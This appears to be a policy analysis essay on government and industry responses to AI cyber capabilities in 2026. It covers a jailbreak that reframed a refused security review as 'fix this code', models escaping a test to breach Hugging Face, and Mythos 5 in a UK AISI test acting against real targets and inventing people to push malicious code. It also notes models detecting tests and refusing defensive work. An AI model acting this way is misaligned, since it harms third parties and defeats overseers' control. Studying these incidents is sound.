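Some journalists then used the quotation to explain the order. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* suggested that the quotation supplied "the missing context". It also dated the test to 11 June, one day before the ban, but that was the date of Warner's hearing, and Rudd had already told him about the test by then. There is no evidence that Warner's statement caused the order, and the detailed press accounts of the calls between officials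 and Anthropic do not mention it. The test itself could have had some influence, since the NSA presumably knew the results when the White House asked it to review the Fable 5 jailbreak, but nobody has reported that it did.

Warner's argument hardly depended on the mistake. He was calling for mandatory testing of the strongest models before release, and a model that finds flaws in classified systems within hours is a good reason for such testing even if it cannot exploit them. He also came to share one of the practitioners' complaints. In an August letter, released as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), he and four other senators pressed the administration for clear standards and asked how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable flaws from capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk.

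### Other tools and the backlog of flaws

A vulnerability researcher quoted by Reuters, who had early access to Mythos, said practitioners had been using AI for months, if not years, to find "more bugs than we know what to do with". The researcher said the hard part was checking the reports, deciding which ones mattered, and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official who now works at the security firm Halcyon, said that most threats still did not rely on AI and that criminals were already completing ransomware attacks in under an hour.

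The same researcher also described a real improvement. "[W]ith a weaker prompt", Mythos finds more than earlier models, which needed long, detailed instructions. An expert who already knew how to write those instructions gains little from this, but an unskilled attacker might gain a lot. Practitioners who judge Mythos by its benefit to their own work may therefore underestimate how much it helps other people.

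Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, gave a reason to doubt that novices would gain so much. He said Mythos scans large amounts of code faster and helps experienced staff reduce false alarms, but getting the most out of it takes a lot of computing power and a well-built harness, the software and instructions that surround a model while it works. He compared a newcomer using it to someone who has only ridden a bike getting into a Formula One car. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected the industry to remove this barrier "pretty quickly". Interviews with experts cannot settle how much novices gain, so researchers would have to watch novices use the model to find out.

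If GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model can do what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers, then restricting Fable 5 achieves little. But the existence of similar tools does not show that the danger is small, though practitioners sometimes draw that conclusion. Several models that can each help an attacker are worse than one, and officials may be right about the danger even if they noticed it late.

The backlog of unfixed flaws is also a poor reason for calm, because an attacker needs only one. If models help both sides find flaws much faster but companies fix them no faster than before, attackers will have more to choose from. On 11 May Google announced what it called the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a mass scale. Google sells both AI and security services, but if its account is right, criminals were already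 well beyond the early steps when Reuters published its analysis.

The backlog supports a different remedy. If repair is the bottleneck, money and staff for repairs will do more good than a ban on one model. Much of the industry shares this view. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies asked for collective action to secure hospitals, water plants and other critical services, and many of them would earn money from that work.

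### The open letter against the June order

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the security startup Corridor, organised the practitioners' main public response to the order. His open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, went to Lutnick and Cairncross on 14 June. It had over 40 signatures that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), about 100 by the next day (Kahn, *‘Fix this code’*, 2026) and nearly 150 by 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

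Of the 126 people who had signed when SC Media looked at the list, at least 26 were current or former heads of security at companies, and 21 were chief executives. The signatories included Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos; Zoom's head of security; a principal engineer at Google; and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer. Moussouris also signed.

The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good". They said AI had been writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. They argued that the order had taken the best tools from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", while Chinese models that anyone can download were only months behind. They wanted the models returned, and they wanted future rules to rest on scientific evidence and restrict models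 no more than public safety requires. Defense One (2026) reports that they also asked for a democratic rule-making process, with input from industry and academia, and for transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix a problem.

Stamos told Axios that the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, which is code that shows a flaw is real. Security teams use proofs of concept to understand what they have to fix, and attackers can use them as a blueprint. He said only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn them into fully autonomous attacks. The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. The letter's "not uniquely good" claim therefore holds for the tasks in Amazon's report, but by Stamos's own account the Mythos models could do something more dangerous that Fable 5 could not.

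The letter's claims that the models are ordinary and that defenders badly need them are also hard to reconcile. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said its statements "contradict each other", SC Media reports. If GPT-5.5 reviews code just as well, defenders could have used it instead for 18 days. If they already have more flaws than they can fix, losing a model that finds more does them little harm. Korman added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic had given access to only about 200 organisations.

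In a post for Luta Security, Moussouris describes a loop that defenders run every day, in which they find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. A model that helps with the whole loop adds to the backlog of flaws but also shortens it. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's refusal by asking it to "fix this code" instead of asking for a security review, and Moussouris considers that request an ordinary part of the loop. Kahn notes that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could make the same request to locate flaws.

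Her work on export controls also provides a precedent. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it covered people who report flaws to software makers or help victims of attacks, and negotiating exemptions for them took years. The June order had a similar fault. Straight Arrow reports that it cut off UK AISI, one of the few bodies that could have independently tested how much the jailbreak unlocked.

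Nobody appears to have measured what defenders lost in those 18 days, but a later case suggests what such a loss can look like. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network. According to the letter from Warner and his colleagues, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work. Those refusals came from the models' safeguards, not an export order, but Stamos feared that the order would also push developers toward models that refuse defensive work. He told Axios it had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier are consistent with his concern.

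Many of the signatories sell security products or depend on these models for their work. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who writes the blog flyingpenguin, puts the most emphasis on this in *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*. In April the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, which warned companies that AI had cut the time between discovering a flaw and weaponising it to hours. Ottenheimer found that four people who had worked on that paper, including Moussouris, then signed the June letter. He argues that describing the threat as large helped sell security programmes in April, while describing it as small helped keep a product on the market in June.

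Ottenheimer overstates the contradiction. He compares the April paper's claims about AI attacks in general with the letter's claims about one jailbreak, and someone can consistently believe that AI will make attacks much worse and that this order would not help. His only evidence about motive is that both positions suited the people who held them. Still, readers have reason to discount the phrase "without any real risk", which is hard to reconcile with the April warning. Ottenheimer also calls the order incoherent.

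### Why officials might accept the worst case

Practitioners tend to blame ignorance for the gap. Research on earlier cyber scares offers more specific explanations. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), by Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, examined influential American warnings about cyberwar. It found that the warnings described catastrophes but gave the public very little evidence it could check. It compared this with the period before the Iraq war, when the government asked people to trust intelligence they could not see. The warnings also treated spying, crime, vandalism and war as one threat, so evidence of the common, milder kinds seemed to support fears of the worst. The agencies and contractors giving the warnings stood to gain from larger budgets. Brito and Watkins wanted officials to drop the apocalyptic language,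 declassify evidence, and treat the different dangers separately.

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, studied what he called "cyber-doom" scenarios, stories in which a computer attack brings down a whole society. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), also published by Mercatus, he argued that these stories persuade people partly because they draw on much older fears of technology out of control. He compared them with past blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities, in which people rarely panicked and societies seldom collapsed. He worried that officials who planned for such scenarios would choose centralised, military responses and neglect the ability of ordinary institutions to recover.

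Parts of this view fit 2026 well. The government kept its evidence for the June order secret, and Warner's remark shows how easily listeners can mistake a flaw for a break-in. But public evidence is much better than it was in 2011, because UK AISI and others now publish tests of what models can do. Past false alarms are also weak evidence about a new kind of tool. Lawson's cases concern the collapse of societies, but an attack can do serious harm well short of that, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017 when it caused billions of dollars of damage.

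Ignorance probably explains part of the government's response. Axios reported in June that several people had recently left the White House and that the administration had sidelined the main civilian cyber agency, which raised doubts about how much expertise remained. Yet officials could consult the NSA before the order, and Warner got his information from the NSA's director.

Some of the exaggeration comes from people who know the technology well. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne complained by September that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments", after AI agents from several developers had broken out of tests and onto the open internet. Johnson (2026) quotes him and several former officials in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. One of them, Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cyber agency, said that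 companies could manage the risk by monitoring agents and limiting their permissions. He did not think governments should stand back, and saw the incidents as a failure by both regulators and industry.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning", because Amodei did not explain how the agents would break in, stay in place or evade the police. If Martin is right, an official who repeated the warning would be exaggerating the threat, but the exaggeration would have come from the head of the company that built Mythos.

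## The view that the alarm is warranted

Officials can defend their alarm without claiming that Amazon's jailbreak was dangerous. Their best argument is that models improve faster than anyone can establish what they can do, so a government that waits for proof of harm will be assessing older models than the ones attackers are using. Some of the evidence is also secret, and nobody can take back a copied model or undo an attack. The developers, who know the models best, have themselves called them dangerous.

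Much of this is compatible with what practitioners say. Even if Mythos was only somewhat better than earlier models, officials can answer that several such improvements in a year would add up to a serious danger.

### Planning for next year's models

Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, made this argument in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they said UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They added that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously, and asked businesses to plan for another year of rapid growth.

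Doubling every eight months multiplies a quantity by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. But Kendall and Jarvis did not say what was doubling. It was probably the length of task a model can finish, and a model that handles tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. An estimate of a recent speed-up also relies on only a few recent models.

The ministers did not mention that the networks in UK AISI's tests were undefended. A week later, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services that the same evaluation had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Ofcom still called this a clear escalation, but readers of the ministers' letter would have pictured a much bigger jump than readers of Ofcom's.

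The ministers' requests were modest. They wanted boards to discuss cyber security, companies to get a basic security certificate, and everyone to sign up to a free warning service. These steps also protect against ordinary criminals, so the advice was sensible even if the ministers had overestimated Mythos.

NIST's schedule lends some support to the argument that proof comes too late. The agency will still be taking comments on its draft guidance for measuring uplift ten and a half months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If capabilities really double every four months, they will have grown about sixfold by then.

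The claim that a release cannot be undone is true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. It is less true of Fable 5, which Anthropic runs on computers it controls and switched off within hours on 12 June. Rivals can still copy some of a hosted model's skill by training another model on its answers. PYMNTS's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* notes that Google has tracked such "distillation attacks".

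Open models are also catching up without any theft. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* puts them six to eight months behind the leading companies. With that lag, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would be free to download between October and December 2026. The practitioners who signed the June open letter cited the same short lag to argue that restricting Fable 5 was pointless. Officials can reply that a delay of a few months is useful if hospitals and water companies use it to repair their systems. But defenders would need to keep access to the best models during that time, and in June they did not.

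### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, while both models were still offline, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

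The six signatories lead agencies that routinely deal with cyberattacks, so it is hard to attribute their alarm to ministers misreading a summary. However, they gave no evidence for the timeline. CyberScoop notes that they did not specifically cite classified sources and that their reasoning largely matched what outside experts had been saying for months.

It isn't clear exactly what the agencies expected within months. Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* that they had warned of models able to launch attacks that could overwhelm governments and businesses. CyberScoop took them to mean that advanced hacking skills would become widely available to the public. The agencies' own words are vaguer than either version, so it will be hard to tell later whether they were right. A forecast that a downloadable model would match Mythos Preview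 on a named test by December would have been much easier to check.

The agencies told companies to expose fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, replace unsupported software, control who can log in and practice responding to a break-in. They said these actions "are not new". A practitioner who thought the warning was overblown would probably recommend the same steps.

Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, accepted the warning and said that China was months, "if not now weeks", from matching American models. He concluded that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure needed to use advanced American models to find flaws first. At the time, they could not use either of Anthropic's newest models because of an order that his party's administration had issued on security grounds.

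### Evidence the public cannot see

Administration officials made strong claims about Mythos and published little to support them. On 4 June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put it in a category of "cyber weapons", according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). After the June order, another official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, though Michael praised the company for supporting early government access to such models.

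The officials may have had better evidence than they could share. By mid-June the government had tested Mythos on classified systems, which Senator Warner described as a break-in. Publishing the results, or intelligence about hostile states, could expose an agency's sources or help attackers find weaknesses. The lack of public proof is therefore weak evidence that no proof exists.

The less likely officials would have been to give a warning without secret evidence, the more an outsider should trust it on these grounds. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the agencies hold strong secret evidence. Suppose also that agencies with such evidence would warn the public 90% of the time, and that agencies without it would still do so 60% of the time because a warning has few downsides for them. Hearing the warning should then raise the outsider's estimate only from 20% to about 27%.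 If officials instead took a drastic step, one they would take 90% of the time with strong evidence but only 10% of the time without it, the estimate should rise to about 69%.

By this reasoning, the June order looks like better evidence of a hidden danger than the Five Eyes statement. But the 10% figure for the order is probably too low, because the administration had already quarreled with Anthropic and the NSA had reportedly pushed for export controls before the launch.

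Sceptics object that when nobody can check a claim, weak evidence escapes scrutiny as easily as strong evidence. Brito and Watkins made this complaint about the cyberwar warnings of 2011. Legislators with security clearances can check some of the evidence. Warner is one of them, but in August he was still asking the administration how it distinguished fixable flaws from unacceptable dangers, so whatever secret evidence he had seen had apparently not answered that question.

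### What happened outside the tests

Officials can also point to events. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the Google Threat Intelligence Group report behind Google's announcement of 11 May, describes a criminal group whose exploit got past the second login check in a widely used administration tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that Google had "high confidence" that AI played a role, that the group's own errors probably interfered with the exploit, and that the tool's maker has since issued a patch. Google reported no victims. Security Affairs' *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits* quotes Google as saying that by finding the exploit first it "may have prevented its use".

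Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google did not identify the model the criminals used, but did not think it was its own Gemini. Only selected organisations had Mythos Preview at the time, so the criminals probably used a weaker model. If so, the case supports alarm about AI and hacking in general but gives little reason to single out Mythos.

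#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious event came in July at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The company disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It found no tampering with its public models and data, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

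Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the solution to the test. OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and entered an application that another cloud company hosted for a customer. OpenAI's customers lost no data. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and said that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable.

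The intrusion at Hugging Face is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off a developer's products, because Hugging Face caught the intruder and reported it before knowing whose model was involved. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators had wondered whether the summer's incidents were such a stunt. OpenAI benefits when people think its models are powerful, but it also had to admit that it had lost control of them for days.

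This incident is the best evidence against the practitioners' argument that most attacks fail before a flaw leads to damage. The models found unknown flaws, exploited them and broke into a real company that was monitoring its systems. In April, UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended targets. Three months later, another developer's models had broken into a defended one, which is roughly the pace officials had warned about. The damage was still limited, and few attackers could reproduce the conditions, because the models ran with reduced safeguards and used a great deal of computing power.

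The incident does much less to justify the June order. The attack on Hugging Face came from inside a different American company, which was testing a model not available to the public, so an order about foreign access to Anthropic's products would not have prevented it.

Anthropic then reported four similar incidents of its own, on a smaller scale, that occurred during cyber evaluations built by one outside partner. It searched its records and found no others as serious.

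#### The UK AISI test

Also in July, a government tester lost control of the models it was testing. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

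Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The gap is probably less informative than it looks. Most of the actions came from one long episode, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left, so the nine attempts were not independent. UK AISI had also given the models internet access on purpose, switched off the developers' filters, and mistakenly made some of the tasks seem impossible to solve within the rules.

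When UK AISI disclosed the incident in August, it could not say whether the model had understood that its targets were real. Anthropic said at the time that the case showed the need to discuss how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Confusion about what was real is therefore not enough to explain the behaviour. Anthropic's own October review called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested,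 so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

#### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, responded to these events. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model that had entered three outside organisations without permission. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

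On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, and that some argue its research exemption excludes such tests. An investigation would show that European officials took the incidents seriously, but it would add to the evidence about the danger only if it revealed facts the companies had not already disclosed.

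### Whether ordinary security would have been enough

By September several security experts were arguing that well-known precautions could have prevented or contained these incidents. Much of the record supports them. UK AISI credits a careful maintainer and a member of the public who opened a suspicious file in isolation. OpenAI's remedies include stricter isolation, less internet access and closer monitoring, all of which security teams have recommended for decades.

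Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, raised a more extreme fear. He said that people could not "unplug" the strongest models, because they would copy themselves to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former specialist at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replied that these models run only on what are in effect supercomputers, and put the chance of Anthropic's best models escaping to run elsewhere at zero, Johnson reports. Zero is too confident for a forecast about future models, but nothing that happened in July contradicts Tait. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack partly by stopping the tests, and no model is known to have copied itself to outside computers.

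But being able to stop a model only helps once someone notices what it is doing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face around 11 July, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face told the public. A team at OpenAI had seen early signs of unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related incident in early July did not know how significant those signs were. UK AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

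OpenAI and UK AISI know more about these models than almost anyone, and both failed to take ordinary precautions in time. A small water company or a local hospital will probably do worse. UK AISI also warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable model. The sceptics are probably right that known controls work, but officials have reason to worry about how many organisations will have them in place.

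### Doubts inside the companies

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, Axios reported on 24 November in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. This does not fit the practitioners' charge of ignorance. According to Axios, both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

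Axios did not establish what share of the staff held this view, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to join these companies or talk to reporters. But these employees have seen the models, which almost no outside critic has, and their employers lose money when a release is delayed. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face had already shown that internal models can be unsafe.

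The employees feared that the company itself might be unable to control a model it had not yet released, which is a different danger from the one behind the June order. Their fears support officials who want to prepare for next year's models, but have little bearing on whether Amazon's researchers had found anything dangerous in Fable 5.

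## The view that incentives and weak procedure distort the response

Several policy researchers doubt that better technical advisers would stop officials from misreading AI findings. The people who bring findings to a government usually gain or lose by its response, and the US government has no settled way of weighing what they bring. Even an official who understood every test would have the same sources and the same improvised process. On this view, the government tends to ignore a danger until someone powerful raises it, and then to crack down.

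### Who holds this view

In May, more than a month before the order against Fable 5, Dean Ball warned of an overreaction in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. He wrote that senior officials had consistently underrated the catastrophic risks of AI, and that he had long feared they would panic once a danger became vivid enough. The White House had recently refused to let Anthropic give Mythos to more companies. Ball could find no formal process behind the refusal and no law that authorised it, and described American policy as "Just 'cause we said so". He called this a de facto licensing system, and worse than the Biden administration's approach, which Trump's supporters had considered draconian.

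Ball thinks overreaction could do more damage than underreaction, however good the models become. Companies that maintain software want its flaws fixed, but governments also want to keep some flaws secret for their spies and military hackers to use. Restricting the strongest models would therefore give more control to the only legitimate users with a reason to keep software insecure. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it spies on foreign systems and its director decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409. But nobody has shown that this influenced the June order. The government also restored Mythos 5 to selected American organisations before it restored Fable 5, which would be odd if officials wanted to stop companies from finding flaws.

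Leicht and Phillips-Robins, writing in July, put more weight on luck, warning of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to hear about and miss whatever developers conceal. A company that found its next model could help someone make a biological weapon might then keep quiet, since no rule would force it to tell the government and telling might bring a crackdown. So far the evidence for this fear is weak, as OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious incidents in the two months after the order. However, those incidents affected other organisations, which might have made them public anyway, whereas a dangerous test result inside a company has no outside victim to report it.

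The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, is more concerned about who gains power. Its *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that model reviews and export controls can protect the public but can also be used to punish a company that has displeased the government. The think tank is also concerned about developers' power. At launch, Fable 5 did not tell users when it passed a request to a weaker model because its safeguards had flagged a possible attempt to copy its skills. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June.

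The Stimson Center also argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from repairing systems. The administration has proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber agency. Excessive fear of AI hacking alone would be unlikely to lead to such a cut.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue more broadly that institutions, the established ways a society organises knowledge, work and government, are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They expect models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to remain widely available, so they want more work on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. They do not discuss the Fable order, but if they are right about availability, taking one model offline does little to protect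 a hospital from the many others it will soon face.

These writers also have interests. Ball recommends that government-licensed private bodies check developers' safety claims. He is affiliated with Fathom, a non-profit that works on legislation for such bodies, though he says he did not help draft the legislation or lobby for it. Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new research organisation devoted to the problems they describe.

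### What each party gains

A developer that calls its model dangerous is also advertising the model's capability. Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that people should discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent can check them. But a reputation for danger also harms the developer. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, and in June officials held its own warnings against it. Like the practitioners Ottenheimer criticised, Anthropic gained from talk of a large threat in April and of a small one in June.

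People who play down a model can also have an interest in doing so. Newport cites a report that small, cheap models had recovered much of Mythos's analysis. A reader replied that the experiment came from Aisle, a company with its own AI security product, and that Aisle had given the small models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. Aisle benefits if customers believe they can do without Mythos.

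Security vendors gain customers when people are afraid. In October 2025 a trade magazine reported on a survey, paid for by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The survey measured respondents' fears and contained no evidence that such attacks were happening.

Amazon's interests are less clear. It is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but it also develops models that compete with Claude. A shutdown of Fable 5 stood to hurt its investment and might have helped its own models. Amazon also had reason to worry about being blamed if it said nothing and someone then misused the model. Because these motives conflict, Amazon's commercial position is weak evidence of why Jassy raised the jailbreak with officials.

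The administration was in a dispute with the company it was regulating. Anthropic and the Pentagon had clashed publicly over military use of Claude, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers the government considers a security danger. CyberScoop reported that at a closed briefing in May, members of Congress asked what effect the designation was having and whether the federal government was using Mythos. By mid-June, intelligence agencies had used Mythos to test classified systems, so the government was using Anthropic's technology for security work in the same few months that it treated the company as a security danger.

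The government may also have lost some expertise because of the quarrel. According to Ball, the White House fired CAISI's newly hired director because he had come from Anthropic. Someone who had worked there would probably have understood the jailbreak better than the officials on the calls in June. He would also have been judging his former employer, which was a legitimate concern, but the White House could have addressed it by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic.

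Congress depends on interested parties too. Witnesses at a hearing on 4 June included a Google vice president, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, and the chief executive of Corridor, the startup where Stamos works (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). These people know the subject well, but legislators who wanted to check what they heard had few independent experts to ask.

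### The ransomware paper

In April 2025 two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that AI had driven 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024.

Their data did not show this. They counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to eight gangs they called "AI-enabled". That figure includes every attack by those gangs, so a gang that had used AI only once, to polish a single email, would have had all its attacks counted.

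The evidence for the labels was also poor. The paper's table cites CISA advisories for four of the eight gangs, and those four made 1,707 of the attacks. Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. Without those four gangs, the share falls to 20%. For Akira, a gang that made another 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title described the gang as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers.

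In September the trade press repeated the figure with even less caution. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic came from comprehensive, real-world data. At the end of October, practitioners began ridiculing the paper. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of the gangs, called its findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT took the paper offline within days. Siegel replied that its main points were that criminals were using AI more and that someone should find a way to measure this, a much weaker claim than the one in its subtitle.

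Safe Security sells an AI-driven system for measuring cyber risk, and the paper advised companies to use AI to manage that risk. Companies also pay to join the MIT programme that published the paper. Gooding was writing for Socket, another security company, but anyone can check her point about the advisories.

Experts quickly discredited the number once they examined it, but by then it had stood for more than six months with a university's name attached. No government is known to have acted on it, so the case is better evidence of how a vendor's claim gains authority than of how such claims change policy.

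### The espionage report

Legislators did act on a claim that Anthropic made two weeks later. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

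The estimate covers only the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided what to steal. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But people had also built the framework that directed Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. That is a large saving in labour, but only for a group skilled enough to build the framework.

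Anthropic acknowledged some of the weaknesses, writing that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic also exaggerated at first in its online summary, claiming that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

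Researchers complained mainly about what Anthropic had left out of its report. It published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines or digital fingerprints of their files, which reports of this kind usually include so that other organisations can check whether the same group has attacked them. Beaumont said that defenders could do nothing with the report and could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack, but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had speeded up or how often people had to step in. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts the report with one from the security firm Volexity, which a month earlier had published indicators for another group that it believed was using AI. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared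 indicators privately with companies and research labs, which helped those organisations but left others unable to verify the company's account.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went much further and told Senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their favor. LeCun thought Anthropic was trying to get open models regulated out of existence. He was not a neutral judge, because Meta had released open models of its own.

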